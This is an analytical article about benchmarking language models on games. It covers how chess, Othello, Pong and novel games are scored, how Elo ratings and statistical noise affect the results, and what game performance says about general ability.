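Pong has no equivalent of disc loss, because a good player can return almost any ball after almost any single action. In the example from GAMEBoT's prompt, the ball arrives in about 15 frames, and the paddle, which covers heights 59 to 75, has to reach 78. If the paddle moves four units per frame, one frame is enough. The model could move down, the wrong way, for seven frames and still get back in time. Against perfect play, all three actions in this frame therefore have the same value.

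Alternatively, a program can compare the frames the paddle needs to reach the ball with the frames left before the ball arrives, using the arrival height it already computes for GAMEBoT's second Pong question. The action that loses the point is the one after which the paddle needs more frames than it has left. This measure wouldn't count the seven harmless wrong moves before that action, and it doesn't assess attacking play, such as hitting the ball at an awkward angle.

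Moves can also be scored with a trained agent. A deep Q-network, the type of agent in Atari-GPT, estimates the future score that each available action will bring, so the gap between the estimates for its best action and the model's action is a kind of loss. The estimates depend on the opponent and the frame skip that the agent trained with, so two agents could give the same move different losses.

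Lin and colleagues record each Pong match only as a win, draw or loss, so a narrow defeat counts the same as a heavy one. The simplest substitute is the points margin.

### The outcome score

GAMEBoT's outcome score, O, is the total reward a model earned divided by the most it could have earned. In the six games that end in a win, draw or loss, this simplifies to:

O = (wins − losses) / matches

In Othello, an O of 0.35 means winning 67.5% of matches if there are no draws. In poker and the negotiation game, the same score is not a win rate, because the rewards are chips and item values.

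Going first can be a large advantage, so each model in a pair moves first in half the games. With perfect play, Connect Four is a win for the first player, while Othello is a draw. *LLM CHESS* instead has its models always play Black and adds 35 rating points to compensate. In *BotzoneBench*, a model plays each opponent equally often from each seat, and every matchup uses the same 32 random seeds, so all models face the same shuffles in card games.

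A model's O depends on the other players in the pool. Lin and colleagues report 340 matches per model in each game, 20 against each of 16 other models and the random player. In a zero-sum game, the scores of all 18 players should add up to zero. In Othello, the sum is 0.01, which is within rounding error. In Pong, it is −0.68, so the two players' scores in some matches must have added up to less than zero. Perhaps the harness sometimes recorded a loss for both.

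The random player scored −0.27 in Othello. If there were no draws, it won more than a third of its matches against models that had just read a page of strategy advice. GPT-4o mini scored −0.36 and Reka Flash −0.35. Including the random player in the table shows that these two models, both near the bottom, would have done at least as well by choosing moves at random.

### How much of a score is luck

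If every result is 1 or −1, the standard error of O over n matches is:

standard error = √((1 − O²) / n)

The true score, the one a model would get over endless matches, is usually within two standard errors of the measured one. For evenly matched players:

| Matches | Standard error | Usual range around the score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (one GAMEBoT pairing) | 0.22 | ±0.44 |
| 100 | 0.10 | ±0.20 |
| 340 (one GAMEBoT model in one game) | 0.05 | ±0.11 |

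Two equally good models will often finish a 20-match pairing 12–8, giving them O scores of 0.2 and −0.2, and 14–6 is not rare. Totals over 340 matches are much less noisy, but they still can't separate the leaders. In Othello, GPT-4o scored 0.35 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.31. The standard error of the difference is about 0.07, so a gap of 0.04 could easily be due to chance. To separate two models that really differed by 0.04, Lin and colleagues would have needed about 4,300 matches per model, nearly 13 times as many as they ran.

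At the bottom of the table, by the same calculation, the gap of 0.09 between the random player and GPT-4o mini is too small to show that the model was worse than random, but it is enough to rule out that the model was much better.

Matches may also be less independent than the formula assumes. If two models tend to open the same way, 20 matches between them provide less information than 20 unrelated ones. Lin and colleagues left the randomness in each model's word choice at its default setting, partly to avoid this.

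### Averaging two different scales

GAMEBoT's leaderboard ranks models by the mean of O and the intermediate score I. Only O can be negative, so the combined score ranges from −0.5 to 1, and a score of zero has no obvious meaning. Mistral Nemo scores 0.00 overall because it lost more than it won (O = −0.14) and answered a few questions correctly (I = 0.14). The random player answers no questions, but if its I were set to zero, it would score −0.135 in Othello and rank above GPT-4o mini and Reka Flash, which both score −0.175.

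The mean also hides a decision about weights. An evaluator could first convert O to a scale from 0 to 1, by adding 1 and halving it, and then average. That sounds like tidying up, but it halves the influence of match results. These are the ranks of four of the 17 models in Pong:

| Model | By O | By I | By the published average | After converting O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 4 (tied) | 1 | 1 |
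| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2 | 4 (tied) | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 2 | 8 | 7 |

Changing the scale moves Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that kept centering its paddle, up two places. In Othello, Llama 3.1 405B was only sixth in matches but ranks third in the published average because it did well on the corner question. The choice of scale matters much less over all eight games, where converting O would only swap the models in 14th and 15th place. For a single game, it is better to publish O and I separately so readers can see which one a model's rank comes from.

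### Elo ratings

Averages of match results are hard to compare when models have faced different opponents. The Elo system, which chess organizations use to rank players, handles this by giving each player a number and predicting results from the difference between two numbers:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

A draw counts as half a win. Players with equal ratings are each expected to score 50%. A player rated 200 points higher than their opponent is expected to score 76%, and a player rated 400 points higher is expected to score 91%.

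The formula also predicts results between players who have never met. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) rated several models from 32 games each against eight engines. Its own model, Queen, rated more than 600 points above the general-purpose model Sol, which the paper translates into an expected win rate of 97.4%. Queen and Sol did not play each other, so the figure depends on the accuracy of both ratings and on the assumption that a single number captures how well a model plays.

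Predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 500 to every rating in a pool leaves them unchanged. If language models play only each other, the ratings can rank them but can't show whether the top one plays like a beginner or a master, and the scale shifts when models leave the pool. Li and colleagues make this objection to GAMEBoT and similar benchmarks, and also object to the number of matches required. With 17 models and a random player, GAMEBoT needs 153 pairings of 20 matches each, or 3,060 matches per game. With 50 models and no random player, it would need 24,500. If each of the 50 instead played 32 matches against each of five fixed opponents, 8,000 would be enough.

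### Opponents of known strength

Engines with known ratings fix the scale. *LLM CHESS* treats the rating of each version of its engine, Dragon 1, as given. It then finds the rating at which the formula's expected score for the model equals the score it actually got. The method assumes that the engine's ratings are right and that the formula describes how the model does against each version. For OpenAI's o3, rated 758 overall, the formula fits poorly. The last column is the rating o3 would have received if it had played only that version, including the 35 points for playing Black:

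| Engine's rating | o3's score | Rating from this opponent alone |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 82% | 548 |
| 750 | 72% | 948 |
| 1375 | 3% | 806 |

o3's rating changes by 400 points depending on its opponent. Either the engine's weaker versions are closer in strength than their ratings imply, or o3 lost some games no matter who it was playing. A model that fails to finish one game in six regardless of opponent will get too low a rating against weak opponents, because it can never score the 95% that a strong player would.

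Lopsided matches also give less precise ratings. After 30 games against an equal opponent, the standard error of a model's rating is about 63 points. Against an opponent the model beats 97% of the time, it is about 186 points. A model that wins every game has no finite rating. A good set of opponents therefore includes some close to the model's strength, which the evaluator doesn't know in advance.

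ChessBenchLLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a live table, anchors its ratings to four players: one that moves at random, rated 400, two Maia engines, which imitate human players, and a stronger engine. It uses Glicko-2, a refinement of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. In November 2026, its top language model, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium reasoning, had a rating of 2243 after 13 games, with a 95% range from 2038 to 2449. Claude Fable 5.2 at medium reasoning had played one game, and its range was wider, from 515 to 1881.

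Fixed opponents make it possible to compare results across studies. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *ChessArena* that none of their 13 models beat Maia-1100, an engine they describe as human amateur level. ChessBenchLLM rates 20 language model entries above the same engine, though some are the same model at different reasoning settings. The two evaluations use different harnesses.

Published ratings of the same model can differ by hundreds of points. *LLM CHESS* rates o3 at 758 and ChessBenchLLM rates it at 1334. Much of this gap comes from where each scale starts. *LLM CHESS* puts a random player at −122 and ChessBenchLLM puts one at 400, so o3 is 880 points above random on the first scale and 934 on the second. Chessdom reports an estimated human rating of 1686 for o3 in Kaggle's 2025 ranking. Kaggle's organizers based that ranking on more than 40 matches per pairing, although Google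 had announced over a hundred. The ranking doesn't include a random player, so the same correction isn't possible.

The test harness can affect a model's result more than the choice of rating scale does. In *LLM CHESS*, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored about 48% against the random player. On ChessBenchLLM, the same version has a rating of −53, which is 453 points below the random player and predicts a score of about 7% against it. ChessBenchLLM's rating depends on how often a model forfeits by breaking the rules as well as on how well it plays. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* estimates reliability and playing strength separately. It uses about 38,000 matches between 57 models and human players in 30 games to estimate the chance that a match ends prematurely and the likely result if it doesn't.

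*BotzoneBench* replaces ratings with a ladder of conventional game programs, starting with one that plays at random. Each level typically beats the one below it in 70% to 90% of matches, and a model moves up when it wins at least half of its decisive games against a level. Those win rates correspond to Elo gaps of 147 to 382 points, so two models one level apart may be close or far apart in strength. A model can also pass a level by luck. At a level with a single program and 32 games, a model that would win 40% of games in the long run has about a one in six chance of passing.

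Gemini 3 Pro reached level 4 of the ladder in Othello with a figure of 75%. According to the paper's text, this figure measures progress to the next level and is twice the win rate, so Gemini 3 Pro probably won 37.5% of its games at that level. The caption of the results table calls the figure a win rate, but a model that won 75% of its games should have moved up to level 5.

Lin and colleagues argue that an engine that always plays the same way leads models into a small set of positions, which makes it easier to do well from memory, while a pool of language models produces more varied matches. *BotzoneBench* partly addresses this by using up to four programs of different types at each level. For Othello, a more direct solution is the engine Egaroucid, which has a setting that makes it play bad moves at random. The user can choose how many discs it may give away in the opening, the middle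 and the end of the game. An evaluator could use this setting to build a ladder of opponents, each weaker than the last by a known number of discs per match, and none would play the same match twice.

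## What the results show about current models

GPT-4o, the best of the 17 models tested in GAMEBoT in 2024, is now several generations old. Many well-known findings about how badly language models play games come from models of its age or from the reasoning models that followed in 2025. Newer models have overturned some of those findings, so a result is hard to interpret without knowing the date of the models tested.

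### 2024: larger models led, but not in every game

Lin and colleagues report that larger models consistently beat smaller ones from the same family, which is true of the average match result across GAMEBoT's eight games but not of every game. In Surround, Gemini 1.5 Flash came fifth and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro came 12th. The gap of 0.79 between their scores is far too large to be luck.

The models' ranking also changed from game to game. GPT-4o had the best match results in five of the eight games, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Surround and the negotiation game, and Llama 3.1 70B in tic-tac-toe. Claude 3 Sonnet was second in Pong but second from last in Surround, where it scored slightly worse than the random player. Both are Atari games that the harness turns into text, so a model's rank in one game was a poor predictor of its rank even in a closely related one.

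These rankings compare language models with each other, and the leader, GPT-4o, was still weak against other kinds of programs. Lin and colleagues had it play 20 matches of each of four games. In Pong and Surround, the opponent was an agent trained by trial and error. In tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, it was a program that searches ahead through possible moves and replies. GPT-4o lost 75 of the 80 matches and drew the other five, with at least 17 losses in every game. The tic-tac-toe result is the clearest sign of weakness, because a player who makes no mistakes can always draw.

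### 2025: reasoning models pulled ahead

A large test from the following year, gg-bench, used games that no model could have seen before. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o1 invent 1,000 two-player games and write the rules and code for each. In one, Isolation, players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13. They may not claim a square next to one that is already claimed, and a player wins by leaving the opponent without a move.

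Verma and colleagues discarded games that crashed, never ended or needed too much computing. For each remaining game, they trained an agent by having it play against itself for a million steps. They kept the game only if one saved version of the agent beat another more than 80% of the time, and used the weaker version as the opponent. This left 126 games, each with an opponent that a better player could beat. The stronger versions won 91% of their matches on average.

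Every language model played 30 matches of each game, for a total of 3,780 matches. The prompt contained the rules, the position and the valid moves, and the harness prompted the model again if it chose an invalid move.

| Model | Average win rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.4% | ±2.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | ±2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 8.9% | ±2.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.5% | ±3.1 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 31.1% | ±5.7 |
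| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 32.5% | ±5.1 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 36.3% | ±6.0 |

The differences within each group are too small to rank the models, but the gap between the groups is clear. Verma and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning is critical for these games. But the comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of reasoning models, because the other models replied with only the code number of their move. GAMEBoT's prompt comparison found that written reasoning helped some ordinary models, so GPT-4o might have won more often if the prompt had let it work through the position first. The reasoning was also expensive, with testing costing $2,547 for o1 compared with $101 for GPT-4o.

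Lin and colleagues' later round of Connect Four supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's o3-mini-high finished first, and its answers about winning moves earned an F1 score of 0.873. The best intermediate score for Connect Four among the 2024 models was 0.19.

*LLM CHESS* found that only the strongest reasoning models could reliably beat a chess player that moved at random. All four semifinalists in Kaggle's August 2025 chess exhibition tournament were reasoning models. According to Chess.com's *OpenAI's o3 Crushes Grok 4 In Final*, o3 won the title and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat o4-mini 3.5–0.5 for third place.

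### Chess in 2026

Liu and colleagues presented ChessArena in July 2026 but tested models from 2025. They ran more than 800 games, and none of the 13 models could beat the amateur-level engine Maia-1100. Most models did better than a player that chose legal moves at random. A few did worse, mainly because they forfeited by making illegal moves.

ChessArena has four modes of play. In bullet mode, the model must give its move without reasoning, and Liu and colleagues found that nearly every model did badly. Blitz mode lets ordinary models choose whether to reason, while standard mode requires reasoning models to do so. In blindfold mode, the model sees only the moves so far, presented as a conversation, and has to work out the position itself.

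Blindfold mode was hard even for reasoning models. Without a list of legal moves, DeepSeek-R1 chose a legal move in 82.5% of test positions when it could see the board and in 44.6% when it could not. For o3, the figure fell only from 98.0% to 86.9%. The replies of GPT-4.1 and some other non-reasoning models suggested that they were mostly responding to the last move and guessing, without reconstructing the board.

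On 1,008 puzzles from Lichess, o3 solved 55.6%, and no other language model solved more than 14%. Maia-1100 solved 74.6%. A puzzle counts as solved only if every move in the sequence is right, so small differences in accuracy per move lead to larger differences in the share of puzzles solved.

ChessArena's main finding no longer describes the strongest models. ChessBenchLLM also rates Maia-1100 and o3, and it puts o3 294 points below the engine, close to ChessArena's 272. (The two rating scales differ in other ways, so the close match is partly luck.) Several newer models have since passed not only Maia-1100 but also Maia-1900, which imitates stronger players:

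| Player | Released | Rating | 95% range | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | November 2026 | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (medium) | February 2026 | 2037 | 1923 to 2152 | 60 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | September 2026 | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | November 2025 | 1963 | 1813 to 2112 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | November 2026 | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 |
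| *Maia-1900* | | 1816 | fixed | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 |
| *Maia-1100* | | 1628 | fixed | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | July 2026 | 1587 | 1416 to 1758 | 23 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1334 | 1079 to 1589 | 27 |
| *Random player* | | 400 | fixed | |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | April 2026 | 378 | 258 to 498 | 38 |

The words in brackets are reasoning settings. The results for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro are the most certain, because their whole ranges are above Maia-1900 after about 60 games each. Claude Fable 5.2 may or may not be stronger than Maia-1900. The site doesn't list GPT-6.2 Astra.

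ChessBenchLLM converts its ratings into rough equivalents on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. GPT-6 Astra is rated about 1760 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 2130, which would make them respectable to strong club players. The site's creator expects the models to perform below these ratings against people, who are better than engines at finding and exploiting systematic weaknesses.

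Progress has been uneven. GPT-5.5 came out a year after o3 and plays far worse, at about the level of random moves. Illegal moves don't seem to be the main reason, because GPT-5.5 chose a legal move on its first attempt 97.2% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash had a similar rate, 97.9%, and is rated 1866 on its medium setting.

The reasoning setting greatly affects some models' ratings. Gemini 3 Pro is rated 1963 on high and 623 on medium, while GPT-5.5 got its best rating, 523, on low.

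The oddest entry is GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 model that is rated above Maia-1100 even though it doesn't reason before answering. It is the best non-reasoning model on the site. Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by the researcher Nicholas Carlini, who found that a GPT-3.5 model could play chess when the prompt looked like the written record of a game. They attribute this ability to memorized patterns rather than reasoning. ChessBenchLLM's prompt includes the moves in the same notation, so the model may be continuing a game record as it would any other text.

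### Kaggle Game Arena, Othello and Atari

Gemini models also led in Google's own arena. In early February 2026, Kelly reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both chess and Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify the werewolves among them through conversation. The Werewolf standings were from January 22. Kelly called the improvement over Gemini 2.5 significant.

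Google runs this arena with Kaggle, which it owns, so an independent check is useful. ChessBenchLLM provides one for chess, and its nine highest-rated language model entries are all versions of Google's Gemini.

The two Gemini models led the arena's rankings only in chess and Werewolf. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that they led all of the rankings, which by then were supposed to include poker, but Gemini 3 Pro lost money overall in the arena's poker matches. These standings are from the start of 2026, and Google has since released Gemini 4.

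Othello and Atari have had less attention. The best result on BotzoneBench's Othello ladder is from the Gemini 3 generation, and the strongest models in *AtariBench* date from early 2026. There seem to be no published Othello or Atari results for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Their chess ratings suggest that they would do better than their predecessors at Othello, but not by how much.

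### Learning an obscure board game

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested whether models improve at an unfamiliar game when they play it ten times, as people usually do. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, chose Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game in which one player explores a wilderness and completes objectives. The game is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorized it, and it needs little spatial reasoning. The part used in the test takes an experienced person two to four hours.

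GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played this part 10 or 30 times. They had the rulebook and a database of cards, and they could take notes between playthroughs. Only the last fifth of the playthroughs counted, so the models could experiment before then. According to the report, published on July 1, the models did not improve with practice. All three completed far fewer objectives than an expert, who completed 20 of 21.

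The models' main weakness was handling fatigue. Obstacles and hostile creatures cause fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck, and the in-game day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and gets about 15 rounds per day. Random play takes 3.5 and gets about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both took 2.1, which gave them fewer than eight. They also kept choosing similar decks, although the strongest deck may be able to score twice as much as the weakest. When Epoch AI added an expert's strategy advice to the prompt, the models completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A more detailed guide later produced a larger gain.

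Epoch AI concluded that models remained fairly limited by what they had seen in training, but GPT-6 Astra's results weakened that conclusion less than three months later. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page reports that the best models now score above the median human on average and occasionally match the top human. The human median is rough because it comes from only 13 people, mostly recruited through the researchers' own contacts. However, they were paid and had up to ten playthroughs each to learn the game.

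Part of GPT-6 Astra's initial jump came from one card, which lets a player avoid much of the game's fatigue and travel. The best human player had also relied on the card, while earlier models had used it without exploiting it. Epoch AI banned the card in September because it wanted to measure learning rather than the discovery of a single trick. GPT-6 Astra's published score comes from runs without the card. Tests on several other models showed no significant change from the ban.

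There is now some evidence of learning too. Epoch AI measures it by comparing a model's score after ten playthroughs with its score when it gets only two and has to do its best immediately. In July, the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setup, and other leading models had gained two or three.

These scores also depend on the harness, which condenses a conversation into a summary when it gets too long. Condensing earlier raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or nearly three objectives, and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9. An outside audit in July praised the game but concluded that the setup for notes and summaries probably understated how well models can learn. Epoch AI agrees that the setup doesn't measure the upper limit.

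### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract, turn-based puzzle games that come without rules, so the player has to discover the goal and the effect of each action by trying things. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, reports the model's scores on the games, some of which it keeps private. ARC Prize used two harnesses. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

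| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

In the standard harness, the score depends heavily on how long the model thinks before each action, but thinking time hardly matters when the model keeps its reasoning. A likely explanation is that a model that forgets its reasoning needs a lot of thought to work out the game again from its notes on every turn. The studies of memory described earlier found the same pattern with weaker models.

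With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and calculated each level's median only from those who finished it, so people who failed a level didn't make the median easier to beat. The benchmark's designers had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, because a program might need far more exploration to solve a level.

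ARC Prize points out that the games are small and fully predictable and have fixed goals, so doing well at them doesn't show that a model could handle an open-ended task. But the result does show that language models can play some games they haven't read about.

### Choosing moves or writing a player

In all of these tests, the model chooses each action itself. A model can instead write a program that plays the game. This solves the problem of slow replies, because a finished program can act on every frame. Speed matters in StarCraft, a strategy game in which both players build bases and armies without taking turns.

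McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, gave nine models one hour each to write such a program, or bot. Each model started with a skeleton bot that only gathers resources, some standard code libraries, and the source code of three demonstration bots. During the hour, it could compile its bot, play practice games against other bots and read the logs, but it had no internet access.

Each model did this five times, and each final bot played 18 games against each of 13 opponents. Ten opponents were competitive bots written by people, and three were the demonstration bots. A model's score is its average win rate against these bots, so a new model can be added without replaying the others' games. GPT-6 Astra was clearly first and GPT-6.1 Sol second, while Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 were practically tied, with scores between 37 and 39.

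The best human-written bots were much stronger. GPT-6 Astra's bots won only 7% of their games against the top three, or about 19 of 270. The one-hour limit explains part of the gap, since that is very little time to build a StarCraft bot. But the games used only three maps, which made them easier than a real tournament.

Models that practiced more against strong bots got better results, and McPheeters calls this practice the best predictor of a model's score. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon began playing the strong bots early, while they were still losing to them. This doesn't prove that the practice caused the better results, because a model that programs better has a working bot sooner and so has more time to practice. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37 while practicing almost entirely against weaker bots. McPheeters could test whether the practice helps by setting the practice schedule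 and seeing whether the weaker models improve.

A win by a bot that a model wrote is evidence of a different ability from a win by a model that chooses its own moves. The model writing the bot has to foresee situations, write correct code and use a limited hour well, but it never has to judge a particular position during a match. Some of GPT-6 Astra's runs on ARC-AGI-3 combined both abilities. In a third harness, which let it run code, it built a small set of tools for each game, including programs that read the board and searched for routes. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the human players had neither code nor a scratch pad.

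### What a game score says about other abilities

Chess shows most clearly why a game score shouldn't be read as a measure of general ability. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct is rated more than 1,100 points above GPT-5.5 on ChessBenchLLM, though GPT-5.5 is far more capable at nearly everything else. Among the newest models, Gemini led at chess, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol came out ahead of Gemini 4 Argon at StarSkirmish.

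McPheeters compared the StarSkirmish scores with several general benchmarks. The rank correlation with a widely used index of overall ability was only 0.26, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Muse Wonder Full were near the top of a popular test of command-line work and near the bottom of StarSkirmish. But the scores tracked two tests of difficult programming, as one would expect if the benchmark mostly measures programming. McPheeters suggests that developers may be tuning models for the most popular tests. With only nine models, however, a correlation of 0.26 is compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a strong positive one.

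The rankings in *lmgame-Bench* matched other tests more closely, but those correlations came from only eight models. A stronger test is to train a model on a game and see what else improves. Liu and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model near the bottom of their ranking. They trained it first on conversations about chess and selected reasoning from ChessArena games, then with reinforcement learning in which Stockfish graded its moves. Training raised its rating from 1335 to 1776 in games where the prompt listed the legal moves, the highest rating of any model that doesn't reason at length.

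The trained model also improved on tests of coding, competition mathematics and logic puzzles, so chess training seems to have helped with other reasoning. The Sokoban training in *lmgame-Bench* left school mathematics scores unchanged, but that model already did well on the mathematics test and had little room to improve. The gains from chess training may not have come from chess knowledge, since practice at reasoning carefully toward a checkable answer may help with many tasks.

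The trained model's chess ability was narrow. Without a list of legal moves, it chose moves that were slightly worse than the average legal move, with illegal moves scored as certain losses. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model still depends on memorization.

### New games or familiar ones

Performance on a new game is better evidence that a model can work something out, because the model can't have memorized the game. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are more informative about its adaptability than its chess rating, since chess books and game records are common online.

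The way researchers produce new games can distort the result. In gg-bench, number games made up 20.3% of the games that o1 invented but 36.7% of those that passed the filters. Combat games fell from 31.1% to 9.4%, probably because their rules are harder to program. Verma and colleagues checked ten of the 126 games by hand. All ten programs followed the written rules, although some had built-in limits that weren't in the rules.

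A new game also has no established standard of play. A 36% win rate in gg-bench shows that o1 played better than GPT-4o, but not whether o1 played well, because Verma and colleagues give no human scores and deliberately used the weaker agent of each pair as the opponent. ARC Prize and Epoch AI solved this by paying people to play. Chess has had engines and human ratings for decades, so it is easier to tell how good a model is at chess.

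A game can also lose its novelty once it is public, because developers can train on it. Epoch AI expects that focused training would improve scores at Earthborne Rangers. Verma and colleagues propose generating more games whenever the old ones leak, and using stronger models to make harder ones.

Researchers can test a model on new positions in a familiar game, where continuing a memorized opening doesn't help. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles*, published in December 2025, contains 100 positions that appear nowhere else. Each comes from a simulated game that begins with six random moves by each side, and Stockfish confirms that the position has a single best move. At publication, the best model found that move in fewer than 40% of the positions. Five human players, most of them rated between 1700 and 2400, each tried about 20 of the puzzles and scored between 40% and 75%, although their sample was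 somewhat harder than the full set.

The same method would work for Othello. A program could play the opening at random, and an engine could then grade the model's moves by disc loss.
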